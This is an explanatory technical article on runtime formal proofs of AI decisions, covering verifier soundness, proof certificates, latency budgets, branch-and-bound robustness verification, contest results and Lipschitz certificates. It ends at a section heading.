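# Runtime formal proofs of AI decisions: what can be proved in time, and what the proofs guarantee

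## What counts as a proof of an AI decision

A formal proof of an AI decision is a machine-checked argument that one output or action of an AI system satisfies a precisely stated property. The property might be that a trading order stays below a limit, or that no small change to a photograph would have changed the label a classifier gave it. Chip designers routinely use similar proofs, but they can let a computer work on one for as long as the production schedule allows. A runtime proof has to be ready before the decision takes effect, which for some decisions means within microseconds.

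The value of a proof of an AI decision depends on whether a computer can produce or check it in the time available, what it guarantees about the running system and the world around it rather than a mathematical description of them, and whether it helps anyone understand why the system decided as it did. A proof that does well on one of these criteria may do badly on the others. For example, a computer may be able to check a proof in a microsecond even though the proof guarantees very little.

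### The system, its environment and the property

A formal proof needs a model of the system, a model of the environment, and a property to prove. The system model, S, might be the equations of a neural network (a program that turns numbers into other numbers through layers of simple units with learned weights). The environment model, E, defines which inputs S may receive and, for a machine that moves, how its surroundings may respond. The property, Φ, is a precise statement about the system's behaviour that is either true or false. A system's specification is the full set of properties that its owners require of it. A verifier is a program that takes S, E and Φ and tries to prove or disprove that S satisfies Φ in every situation E allows.

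The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) has an example small enough to do by hand. S is the function f(x) = x, E allows any x within 0.1 of 1, and Φ requires an output of at least 1. The property is false because E allows x = 0.99, which gives an output of 0.99. Such an input is called a counterexample, and a useful "no" includes one. If the threshold in Φ is lowered from 1 to 0.9, the property becomes true, and a "yes" covers every number between 0.9 and 1.1, which no amount of testing could do.

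The third possible answer is "unknown". Suppose a programmer writes the same function as 2x − x, and the verifier tracks only the lowest and highest values of each term. Then 2x lies between 1.8 and 2.2, x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the verifier calculates that the difference lies between 0.7 and 1.3. That range contains every real output, but it is too wide to prove that the output never falls below 0.9, because the verifier doesn't account for both terms containing the same x. It can't find a counterexample either, because none exists. Verifiers that pass ranges through a large network lose a little precision in this way at layer after layer.

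A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. The range-tracking method above is sound but incomplete. Complete methods exist for common types of network, but *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) lists as their main drawback that the problem they solve is NP-complete, so no known algorithm handles every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adds a separate requirement, termination, which means that the verifier always stops after finitely many steps, though these can still take a long time. The first runs to verify one well-known set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with only 300 neurons each, took anywhere from seconds to days, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International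 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

A deadline can therefore take away a verifier's completeness but not its soundness. If a complete verifier is stopped before it finishes, it returns "unknown", as an incomplete one would. It is still sound, because an unfinished search has not declared anything true.

A "no" can also be wrong, because a sound verifier that overestimates the range of outputs may report a violation where the property holds, as the 2019 survey points out. The organisers of VNN-COMP, the field's yearly contest, therefore ask for the counterexample. When tools disagree, the tool that reported a violation has to prove it, and the organisers check by running the network on the input it supplied. There is no equally simple check for a "yes". In 2026 tools earned 10 points for a correct answer of either kind, earned nothing for an unknown and lost 150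 for a wrong answer. Even so, Ladner and colleagues counted at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the thirteen tools. The winner had one and an unfinished prototype had 955. A proof that an algorithm is sound doesn't rule out bugs in the program that implements it.

### Four proofs of one decision

People use "proof of a decision" for at least four claims that overlap little. For example, suppose a car passes a 30 km/h sign, the network behind its camera classifies the sign as 80 km/h, and the car settles at 78 km/h.

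One possible proof establishes that the network is locally robust around this input, meaning that no image within a stated distance of the camera image receives a different label. A typical distance in the competition lets every colour value change by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. Neural network verifiers produce such proofs, and one could well succeed here whether or not 80 was the right label, because local robustness requires only that the label stay the same.

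Another proof shows that the action obeys a rule. If the rule is that the commanded speed must not exceed the recognised limit, the check compares 78 with 80 and passes. This proof does not involve the inner workings of the network, so S now includes only the proposed action and the facts recorded with it. Rule checks on software agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by calling other programs, have this form.

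A proof can also show that a machine stays in a safe set of states. For the car, a state is a combination of positions and speeds, and the safe set might contain every state from which it can still stop behind the vehicle in front. The proof is by induction. The car starts inside the set, and every permitted step from a state inside the set ends inside it, so the car never leaves. E has to include the brakes, the road and what other drivers may do. The claim also covers far more cases than a claim about one camera image. In a VNN-COMP benchmark of nine control tasks, each with two to six state variables, verifiers have to establish the induction step over an entire bounded state space. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) generalizes the idea. It defines a run as an execution in which every step carries a proof that the rules permit the step and that the safety condition holds after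 it, and it proves that a system stays contained exactly when a certificate of containment exists.

The remaining kind of proof concerns origin. It shows that a stated model, with given weights and a given input, computed a given output. A customer might want such a proof to check that a supplier hasn't secretly substituted a cheaper model. These proofs use cryptographic tools, which can also prove other claims. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026), an agent submits an action with a short certificate that an agreed condition holds, and the recipient checks the certificate without repeating the agent's computation. The proposal descends from proof-carrying code, a 1997 scheme in which the producer of an untrusted program supplies a proof that the program meets the recipient's safety policy.

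All four proofs about the car can be correct while it drives at 78 in a 30 zone, because none of them proves that the label matches the sign. To prove that, someone would first have to define what a 30 sign looks like in terms of pixels.

### Searching, checking and running a verified program

The computing time a proof needs depends mostly on which of three jobs the computer does at the moment of decision, and a sudoku illustrates all three. The first is solving the puzzle, which is a search. The program tries digits and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction, so a hard puzzle can take far longer than an easy one. The second is checking a filled grid. The program goes through nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes and confirms that the printed clues are unchanged, which takes the same few steps however hard the puzzle was. But the checker could have a bug, such as a missing test for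 the boxes. To rule that out, someone can prove once, in advance, that the program accepts a grid only if the grid obeys all the rules. The third job is then just to run the proved program, which carries that guarantee on every run without the computer having to prove anything at the time.

Search is the slow step for AI systems too. Ladner and colleagues used a leading verifier to try to prove or disprove local robustness for 10,000 test images on each of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. When time ran out, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries were still unresolved, and for one of the networks it was about one in seven.

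At the other extreme, the engine in *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* decides whether to allow requests to a cloud service, a billion times per second. Its developers spent four years building it in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, and put it into service in 2024. They did the proofs before deployment, so the engine does not have to prove anything new for each request. They set out to guarantee that the new engine behaves the same as the old one, so a mistaken decision that the old engine made consistently would count as correct.

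Checking falls in between, and the time it takes is harder to predict. A filled sudoku grid is easy to check against the rules. Showing that a puzzle has no solution is harder, because the only evidence is a long record of dead ends. Safety properties tend to be like the second case. To prove that no input in a set changes the label, a solver searches for a counterexample and, if there is none, reports "unsatisfiable". Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, stresses that nobody can confirm such an answer by looking at it. The solver has to supply a certificate, which is data that lets a simpler program, called a proof checker, confirm the result.

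His smallest example has two unknowns, x and y, each true or false, and four conditions:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No assignment satisfies all four conditions, and the certificate shows this in two steps. The first step adds the new condition "x", with the hint "1, 2". The checker assumes that x is false. Condition 1 then forces y to be true, which violates condition 2, so x must be true. The second step declares a contradiction, with a hint listing the new condition, then 3 and 4. The new condition makes x true, condition 3 then forces y to be true, and that violates condition 4. The solver had to find by search which conditions to combine and in what order, but the checker only follows the hints, which keeps it small enough for someone to prove it correct.

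*Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) notes that hints of this kind have made checking faster than solving for a leading solver of true-or-false problems. This does not hold in general, and a valid certificate can take too long to check before the decision is due. For the related problem of satisfying as many conditions as possible when not all can hold, *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) found that checking took 42.94 times as long as solving in the median case. The checker ran out of time or memory on 210 of 695 proofs. The paper describes the overhead as too high for practical use, although the work had not tried to optimise checking and faster checkers are in development. For neural networks, the verifier Marabou proves a property by splitting it into cases and records the splits in its proof. The number of splits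 can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025).

Certificates reduce the amount of software anyone has to trust. Verifiers are large programs tuned for speed and are usually infeasible to prove correct, so *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) recommends proving the small checker correct instead. In the experiments of *PICID* (2025), a separate checker found that the verifier's proofs for two "unsatisfiable" answers were invalid. But Philipp found soundness defects in three proof checkers, as well as in five solvers. In his system, AI agents write new checkers along with machine-checked proofs that the checkers are sound, humans review only the specifications, and a solver's answer counts only if a checker accepts its certificate. A rejected certificate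 doesn't show whether the answer is right or wrong. The checker may reject a correct certificate, which reduces coverage but doesn't affect soundness. VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates for "yes" answers; its organisers call that a longer-term goal.

### How long a decision can wait

The latency budget of a decision is the longest time a check may take before the system must act on the decision or drop it. In practice the check shares that time with the system's other work. In trading, competition sets the limit. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) describes how firms on its Eurex derivatives exchange race to respond to market data. *FinHardBench* (2026) places risk checking as a fixed step between computing a trading signal and sending the order. Software agents work more slowly because, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of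 Production AI Agents* (2026) observes, they spend most of their time waiting for a language model or another program. A driving planner, the component that turns sensor data into a path, repeats its work on a fixed cycle; *GridDriver* (2026) and *REINS* (2026) are two recent designs. In chat, the limit is how long the user will wait, and the industry consortium MLCommons (2026) sets figures for this in its speed benchmarks.

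| Decision | Time frame | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Trading order, fastest firms | about 2.8 microseconds from market data to order | Deutsche Börse |
| Access request by a software agent | roughly 100 milliseconds to several seconds per action | *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* |
| Driving plan at 10 cycles per second | 100 milliseconds | *GridDriver* |
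| Highway manoeuvre at 5 cycles per second | 200 milliseconds | *REINS* |
| Chat reply from a large open model | 2 seconds to the first token (word fragment), then 15 milliseconds per token | MLCommons |

Simple rule checks fit easily into some of these time frames. The agent architecture decides on a request in under 10 microseconds, thousands of times faster than the action itself. Trading leaves less time. The exchange's own infrastructure accounts for about 2,787 nanoseconds of the fastest firms' response times, and around ten firms respond in under 2,830 nanoseconds, so they compete over about 43 nanoseconds. WatersTechnology's *NanoSpeed to Provide Ultra-Fast Risk Checks to LSE* reports a product that checks orders against limits on quantity, value and price in under half a microsecond, which could still be more than ten times that margin.

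Driving planners leave less spare time than the table suggests. *GridDriver* needs 32.7 of its 100 milliseconds for planning alone. *AUGUstus* (2026), a driving model that takes 83 milliseconds per plan on a real vehicle, produces 12 plans per second with no idle time between them. Adding 20 milliseconds of checking after each plan would reduce that to fewer than 10. Its fast configuration already omits written explanations, because one of 166 tokens took about 4.5 seconds. A 1,000-second search for a robustness proof would last 10,000 cycles of a planner that runs 10 times per second.

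A check's average running time is a poor guide to whether it fits in the time available. At 10 decisions per second, a check that meets its deadline 99% of the time misses it about once every ten seconds. At the cloud engine's billion decisions per second, a delay that affects one request in a million affects a thousand requests every second. Delays also tend to cluster. Deutsche Börse warns that in short bursts of activity, orders can arrive faster than its system processes them. Queues then form, and firms take longer to place or withdraw orders when prices may be moving.

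The gap between average and worst-case response times depends on the hardware and the method. The benchmarking firm STAC tested a trading system that runs entirely on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers configure for one task, and measured response times of 0.552 microseconds on average and 0.789 at worst. In a language-model benchmark run whose log the chipmaker AMD published, the average request took 17.5 seconds and the slowest took 146. Much of that spread is presumably due to replies varying in length. The run still passed because the benchmark limits only the wait for the first token and the pace of the rest. Proof search times also vary widely. On the same network, some robustness queries finish within 10 seconds and others are still unresolved after 1,000. A measured maximum is only the slowest case observed so far, so a guarantee needs an upper bound derived from the program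 and the hardware.

Some checks will miss the deadline, so the designer has to choose in advance what happens then. A system fails open if the unchecked action goes ahead. It fails closed if it treats a missing answer as a refusal and either drops the action or switches to a fallback, which is a simpler action or controller kept ready. Failing closed is straightforward for an access request, where the user sees an error and tries again. In trading, holding back a new order is usually safe, but holding back a cancellation leaves the firm exposed to a price it no longer wants. A moving car has no neutral option, because it keeps moving whether or not a command arrives.

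*REINS* gives an example of a fallback for that case. When its planner meets a situation for which it has no rule, it asks a language model for one, and the whole process takes 1.59 seconds on average, or about eight planning cycles. In the design for deployment, the car meanwhile takes the best action its existing rules allow or, if no rule applies, the action that keeps the predicted time to collision as long as possible. Choosing that action takes 2.6 milliseconds on average and at most 3.9 in 95% of cases. The other 5% would occur about every four seconds at this cycle rate, but they would overrun the 200-millisecond cycle only if they took about fifty times longer than 3.9 milliseconds. A larger gap is that the closed-loop driving evaluation paused the simulator's clock while the language model worked, so the simulated car never had to drive those eight cycles on the fallback alone.

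## Proving a property of a neural network around one input

A local robustness proof covers the inputs close to one particular input, such as the image a car's camera has just taken. Nobody knows that image in advance, so the verifier has to run while the decision is on hold. Most leading verifiers combine bound propagation with branch and bound. Bound propagation calculates a range that is certain to contain every output the network can produce for those inputs. If the range is too wide to settle whether the property holds, branch and bound splits the problem into cases and calculates a narrower range for each.

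### Bound propagation

Most networks that verifiers handle consist of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a learned weight, adds up the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. So ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−3) is 0.

The simplest bound propagation tracks the lowest and highest value of every neuron. The verifier starts with the ranges of the inputs. To find the smallest sum a neuron can receive, it takes the low end of each input that has a positive weight and the high end of each input that has a negative weight. For the largest sum, it does the opposite. It then applies ReLU to both ends and moves on to the next layer. A classifier scores every label and picks the one with the highest score, so to prove local robustness, the verifier must show that the current label's score minus any other label's score stays above zero.

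A network with two neurons shows where this method fails. The input x lies between −1 and 1, and the network calculates

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂.

The property is y ≤ 1.5. It is true because, for every x, one neuron outputs 0 and the other outputs at most 1. But the verifier finds only that h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so it can conclude only that y ≤ 2. An output of 2 would require x to be both 1 and −1, but range tracking doesn't account for that, as in the 2x − x example. The verifier therefore returns "unknown".

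### Branch and bound

The difficulty comes from undecided neurons, whose sums could be positive or negative. Fixing the sign removes the uncertainty, because a ReLU neuron copies a positive sum and outputs 0 for a negative one. The verifier can therefore split the query at x = 0. If x is between 0 and 1, h₁ equals x and h₂ equals 0, so y ≤ 1. If x is between −1 and 0, h₁ equals 0 and h₂ equals −x, so again y ≤ 1. The two cases cover every allowed input, so together they prove the property.

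Branch and bound repeats this step for as long as necessary:

1. Take a case from the list of open cases. At the start, the only case is the whole query.
2. Calculate bounds for it. If they prove the property, close the case.
3. If they don't, look for a real input in this case that violates the property. If there is one, stop and answer "no".
4. Otherwise choose an undecided neuron and add two cases to the list, one in which its sum is positive and one in which it is negative.

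The answer is "yes" when the list is empty. The process must end, because once every neuron in a case is decided, the network is a linear formula within that case and the verifier can solve the case exactly.

The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose a network has n inputs, each between −1 and 1, and contains a copy of the two-neuron example for each input. Its output y is the sum of the copies' outputs, and the property to prove is y ≤ n + 0.5. Range tracking gives an upper bound of 2 for each unsplit copy and 1 for each split copy. Leaving even one copy unsplit therefore makes the bound on y at least n + 1, which is too high to prove the property. The verifier has to split all n copies in every combination, which produces 2ⁿ cases, or 1,024 for 10 inputs and more than a billion for 30.

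Better bounds avoid the explosion in this example. The verifier can keep two straight lines per neuron instead of two numbers, with one line above the ReLU function and one below it. For sums z between −1 and 1, the line (z + 1)/2 is never below ReLU(z). This gives h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels, which leaves y ≤ 1 without any splits. The same calculation works for n copies at once.

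The lower line can be αz for any slope α between 0 and 1, and the best slope depends on the query. For example, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) has a true maximum of 0.5 when x is between −1 and 1, and the property to prove is y ≤ 0.6. The verifier uses the upper line for the first term and the lower line for the term it subtracts. A slope of 0 gives y ≤ 1, and a slope of 1 gives y ≤ 1.5. The best slope, 0.5, gives y ≤ 0.75, which is still too loose to prove the property. The verifier then splits the range at x = 0. For negative x, both terms are 0. For positive x, the first term is exactly x, and a slope of 1 now gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, which completes the proof.

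The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the field's yearly contest in 2025 and 2026, works largely like this. It improves the slopes of undecided neurons in small steps, feeds the splits back into the bounds, and runs the calculations on a graphics processor (GPU). In real networks, good bounds close most branches early. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports search trees of 163 to 2,535 cases for five image classifiers.

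Each of those cases needs its own bound calculation, which is the slow part. Ren and colleagues noticed that the bounds usually improve steadily from one split to the next. On 72% to 99% of the paths through the trees, depending on the network, the bounds never got worse. Their tool therefore splits several neurons at once and then searches backwards for the point where the case first became provable, skipping many of the calculations in between. On 500 problems, this cut the average verification time by 17% to 30%.

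### Why no known method is fast on every network

In their 2017 paper introducing the verifier Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is this hard because a small ReLU network can represent a logic puzzle. The certificate example had four conditions, "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(y − x) outputs 1 when x is false and y is true, the one combination that violates "x or not y", and 0 for the other three combinations. The neurons ReLU(1 − x − y), ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(x + y − 1) do the same for the other conditions. An assignment solves the puzzle if all four neurons output 0.

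The network's inputs can take values between 0 and 1, and x = y = 0.5 would make all four outputs 0 without solving the puzzle. Two more neurons per variable prevent this, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The property "no input makes the four outputs and these differences all 0" is then true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly decide whether any such puzzle has a solution. It could do the same for the many scheduling, routing and design problems that computer scientists can translate into such puzzles.

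Because verification is NP-complete, a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open. NP-completeness therefore doesn't imply that verification takes exponential time. Even if no polynomial-time method exists, the time needed could grow faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential.

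The argument that verification takes exponential time also assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This was the conjecture that 3-SAT, the version of the puzzle with three variables per condition, takes time exponential in the number of variables. Because the translation into a network is so compact, the hypothesis would have implied that verification takes time exponential in the number of neurons. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an AI-generated proof. Lance Fortnow (2026) writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the proof came with a version that the proof checker Lean had confirmed, and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

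This removes the support for an exponential lower bound, but it doesn't make verifiers faster. For example, a method that takes 2 to the power of n/log₂n steps is subexponential, yet it would need more than 2⁷⁵⁰ steps for n = 10,000. The new algorithm also works only on 3-SAT, so a network verification problem would first have to be translated into that form. Because weights and sums are numbers, the translation may need many true-or-false variables for each neuron, which could cancel the speedup.

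Typical queries can be easy even when the problem is hard in the worst case. The yearly contest includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them in both 2025 and 2026.

### How much the verifiers solve, and how quickly

VNN-COMP, the yearly contest for neural network verification tools, runs all tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each query, and these limits normally add up to no more than six hours per benchmark. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools. α,β-CROWN came first with 1,567 of 1,600 possible points, NeuralSAT second with 1,430 and PyRAT third with 1,228. The top two used a machine with 32 virtual processors and one GPU with 24 GB of memory, while PyRAT used one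 with 64 virtual processors and no GPU.

The main track had 2,699 queries. α,β-CROWN, the winner, solved 95% of them, NeuralSAT 90% and PyRAT 78%. All but one of the winner's 124 unsolved queries concern three sets of image classifiers. The totals don't separate timeouts from crashes and other failures to answer. One easy benchmark raises the overall percentages considerably, since 1,080 of the queries are about sentence classifiers with only 128 hidden neurons.

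The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six of the benchmarks, taken from Kaulen and colleagues for 2025 and Ladner and colleagues for 2026. Parameters are the numbers a network learns in training, mostly weights.

| Network | Parameters | Time limit per query | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
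| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers, 100 labels | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier, 200 labels | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 20 minutes on average (2026) | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

A property counts as "solved" if a tool finds either a proof or a counterexample, and for some networks nearly all the results are counterexamples. One benchmark tests whether networks that read traffic signs are locally robust at five distances. No tool proved any of its 45 properties in either year. In 2025 α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 43 of them, and therefore to at least seven of the nine at the smallest distance. A car that acted only on signs with a robustness proof would have ignored almost every sign these networks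 read.

In 2026 the main track grew to 3,373 queries. α,β-CROWN won again and solved 94%. A newcomer, Vibecheck, came second with 92% and no wrong answers. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. PyRAT stayed third and NeuralSAT dropped to fourth.

An entry called SuperSimple shows how much of this work depends on branch and bound. It looks for a counterexample, calculates linear bounds, and stops if they don't prove the property, without splitting anything. In 2026 it found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982. Some benchmarks leave out queries that simple bounds can prove, so SuperSimple would probably do better on an ordinary selection of inputs. Its 14 wrong answers, all on the logic puzzles, suggest that it has a bug.

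The 150-point penalty for a wrong answer already applied in 2025, so "unknown" was the better answer when the result was uncertain. Even so, on a 2025 benchmark of 50 false properties with hard-to-find counterexamples, NeuralSAT declared 12 of the properties true and CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, declared 18 true. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. There was no bonus for speed in either year, so an answer after 99 seconds earned as much as an answer after one. Developers therefore had little reason to tune their tools for short deadlines, and some of the tools could probably answer faster than they did.

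These proofs would have to become much faster to fit most latency budgets. The best times come from the small collision-avoidance networks. In 2026, α,β-CROWN took 1.5 to 2.5 seconds for many of these proofs and about a third of a second for some counterexamples. That is much faster than the first attempts, but a driving planner that runs ten times per second would go through 15 to 25 cycles during one proof. In the same time, a trading firm that responds in 2.8 microseconds could place several hundred thousand orders one after another. Slower software agents, which take up to several seconds per action, could wait for a proof about a network this small. The image classifiers have time limits of 100 seconds, and in 2026 the winner still left 40 of the 200 queries on the 100-label networks unresolved. Proof search at that speed suits decisions that can wait for minutes, such as sorting medical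 scans that a doctor will read later in the day.

More time would not produce a proof for every input, because many inputs have a counterexample nearby. Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this tends to reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues tested six classifiers trained this way, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One of them, trained for changes of up to 2 on the colour scale from 0 to 255, labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0% of all the test images, the label was correct and the verifier could prove robustness. So about one in five correctly labelled images had no proof, and a system that required one would have to use its fallback even though the label was right. A network of the same type trained for changes of up to 8 labelled only 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% of the images had both a correct label and a proof.

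### From image classifiers to language models

The largest network in the table, VGG-16, is far smaller than current language models. Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many. Even this comparison overstates what the verifiers can do, because the number of parameters is a poor measure of difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 queries allow only one pixel to change, which presumably leaves most of the neurons decided. Other contest networks have more than 60 million parameters but only two to five inputs that can vary.

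The kind of network also matters. Language models are transformers, and the two transformers in the table are image classifiers with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, about a thirteen-millionth of Kimi K2's. Their designers kept them small and replaced one standard component with a simpler one to make verification feasible. They label about 60% of test images correctly. Even so, α,β-CROWN solved a smaller share of the queries about them than about VGG-16. The queries were harder than average because the designers had removed images that simple bounds could settle, but transformers are also inherently harder to verify. Their attention layers, which let each part of the input influence the others, multiply calculated values by one another and pass scores through softmax, a smooth curve that turns them into proportions. A ReLU neuron becomes exactly linear after one split,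 but softmax remains curved however often the verifier splits it, so the bounds improve but the search has no fixed last step.

Verifiers have proved local robustness for these two transformers at a very small distance, where each colour value may change by at most 1 on the scale from 0 to 255. The winner proved it for 123 images in 2026. Another tool, ACT, reported that the property held in all 200 queries, but this is weak evidence because the designers had filtered out most images with counterexamples, so the benchmark was unlikely to expose a tool that wrongly reports robustness. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the contest. According to the organisers' overview, transformers also appear in a benchmark about an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. The property to prove is that the controller's output stays within a set margin of a simpler linear formula. α,β-CROWN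 proved this in 59 of 60 queries and found a counterexample in the other.

The sentence classifiers come closer to language than these two benchmarks do, because they work on the output of a language model. One detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. Each query starts with a sentence and many rewordings of it, such as paraphrases or versions with typing errors. A language model turns each version into a list of numbers, and the query uses the smallest box that contains all the lists. The property is that the classifier gives the same label everywhere in the box. In 2026 it was true for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and false for the other 662.

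Such a proof covers the small classifier but not the language model in front of it. If a user finds a wording the creators didn't anticipate, the language model may place it outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. Research on verifying the language models themselves has begun. *ZonoGPT* (2026), by the team behind NeuralSAT, covers bounds for large GPT models, but none of the benchmarks that the contest's organisers describe requires a proof about the text a language model writes.

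### Reusing an earlier search

A system that makes many decisions with the same network sends its verifier many similar queries, and most verifiers start each search from scratch. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to carry results over from one query to the next.

Suppose the verifier has shown that no counterexample has neuron 3 active (its sum is positive) and neuron 7 inactive. It stores this combination as a conflict. When the search in a later query makes neuron 3 active, it can conclude that neuron 7 must be active too and skip the other case. A search can collect many conflicts, so the method passes them to a separate solver for true-or-false problems. After each bound calculation, this solver checks whether the current case contradicts a stored conflict and whether the stored conflicts determine the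 state of any other neurons.

A conflict remains valid only if the new query is a narrower version of the old one. Both queries must use the same network, and the new one can't allow any additional inputs or count any additional outputs as violations. A combination that had no counterexample in the old query then has none in the new one.

A verifier can reuse conflicts when it searches for the largest distance at which an image is still robust. Suppose it tries a distance of 8 and finds a counterexample. It then tries 4 and can use all the conflicts from the first search, because every image within 4 is also within 8. If the property holds at 4, it tries 6 next. The conflicts from 8 are still valid, but those from 4 are not, because some images within 6 were not part of the query at 4.

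Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to the verifier Marabou and tested it on three tasks: this search for a distance, verification that repeatedly divides the set of inputs into smaller parts, and the search for a small set of input features that is enough to determine the network's decision. The method made verification up to 1.9 times faster.

All three tasks involve a series of queries about the same input or set of inputs, whereas a car's camera produces a new image for every decision. The set of images within a small distance of the new one doesn't lie inside the set around the previous one, even if the two images look almost the same, so the stored conflicts are not valid for it. An engineer could run one search in advance over a much larger set that contains both. If that search proved the property, the car would not need to prove it again for those images. If it found counterexamples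 or ran out of time, its conflicts could still speed up later queries inside the larger set. But even the best speed-up that Elsaleh and colleagues measured would only shorten a two-second proof to about one second, or ten cycles of the driving planner. Methods that avoid the search, such as Lipschitz certificates, which limit how quickly a network's output can change, have a better chance of meeting the planner's deadline.

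## Robustness certificates computed in milliseconds

A Lipschitz certificate replaces the search with a comparison. Before the system goes into service, a program calculates an upper bound L on how fast the network's scores can change as its input changes. For each input, the check then compares the winning label's lead with the largest change that L allows. This takes a few milliseconds on a laptop, out of the 100 milliseconds a driving planner has per cycle. But developers have to train the network to have a small L, which can make it less accurate.

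### The margin check

The margin m(x) is the winning label's score at input x minus the score of some other label. L is a Lipschitz constant of the margin, which means that the margins of two inputs a distance d apart differ by at most L × d. Now take any input x′ within a distance ε of x:

1. The margin at x′ is at least m(x) minus the difference between the two margins.
2. That difference is at most L times the distance from x to x′, and so at most Lε.
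3. Therefore m(x′) ≥ m(x) − Lε, which is above zero whenever m(x) > Lε.

If the winner's margin over every other label exceeds L × ε, no other label can overtake the winner within ε, and the check certifies the input. For example, if the margin is 2.4, L is 5 and ε is 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, so the input passes with 0.9 to spare. The check would succeed for any ε below the certified radius, which is 2.4 / 5 = 0.48.

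The check is sound but incomplete. L has to bound how fast the scores change anywhere, but they may change much more slowly around a particular input. The example would fail the check with a margin of 1.2, even if no input within 0.3 received a different label.

Distance here usually means straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels with values between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.3 lets one pixel change by 0.3 if no others change, or about 76 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. If all 784 pixels change equally, each can move by less than 3 steps. Many contest benchmarks instead limit the change in each colour value separately.

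### Where L comes from

Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result (the bias) and applies ReLU. The spectral norm of the matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. The biases shift both results equally, and ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so neither increases the distance. The product of the layers' norms therefore limits the total stretching. In the last layer, each label has its own row of weights, and the final factor is the length of the difference between two labels' rows. Two layers with norms of 2 and 1.25, followed by rows whose difference has length 2, give the L of 5 in the example.

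L depends only on the weights, so a program can calculate it once for all future inputs. However, the product can be too high because it combines the worst-case stretching of every layer, even if no input causes all of it at once. For example, the earlier two-neuron network, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), outputs the absolute value of x, which never changes faster than x does, so the true constant is 1. But each of its two layers has a norm of √2, so the product is 2. In deep networks, these overestimates multiply across layers.

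*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting L is usually far too large to be useful for an ordinary network. The network may also actually be fragile. In the paper's example, an ordinary classifier labelled a small photograph with a margin of 10.2, but the margin dropped to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a controlled L had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same kind of image. Developers build such networks by using layers that cannot stretch distances and by penalising small margins during training. Many designs use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their inputs without stretching them.

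Training for a small L can reduce accuracy because some images that need different labels are close together. If two such images are a distance of 1 apart, no classifier can label both correctly and be robust around both at a distance above 0.5. The loss of accuracy grows with the distance at which robustness is required. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained a design with two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The version for a distance of 0.14 labelled 57.0% of test images correctly, while the version for a distance of 1 labelled only 41.0% correctly.

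### A certifier with proved code

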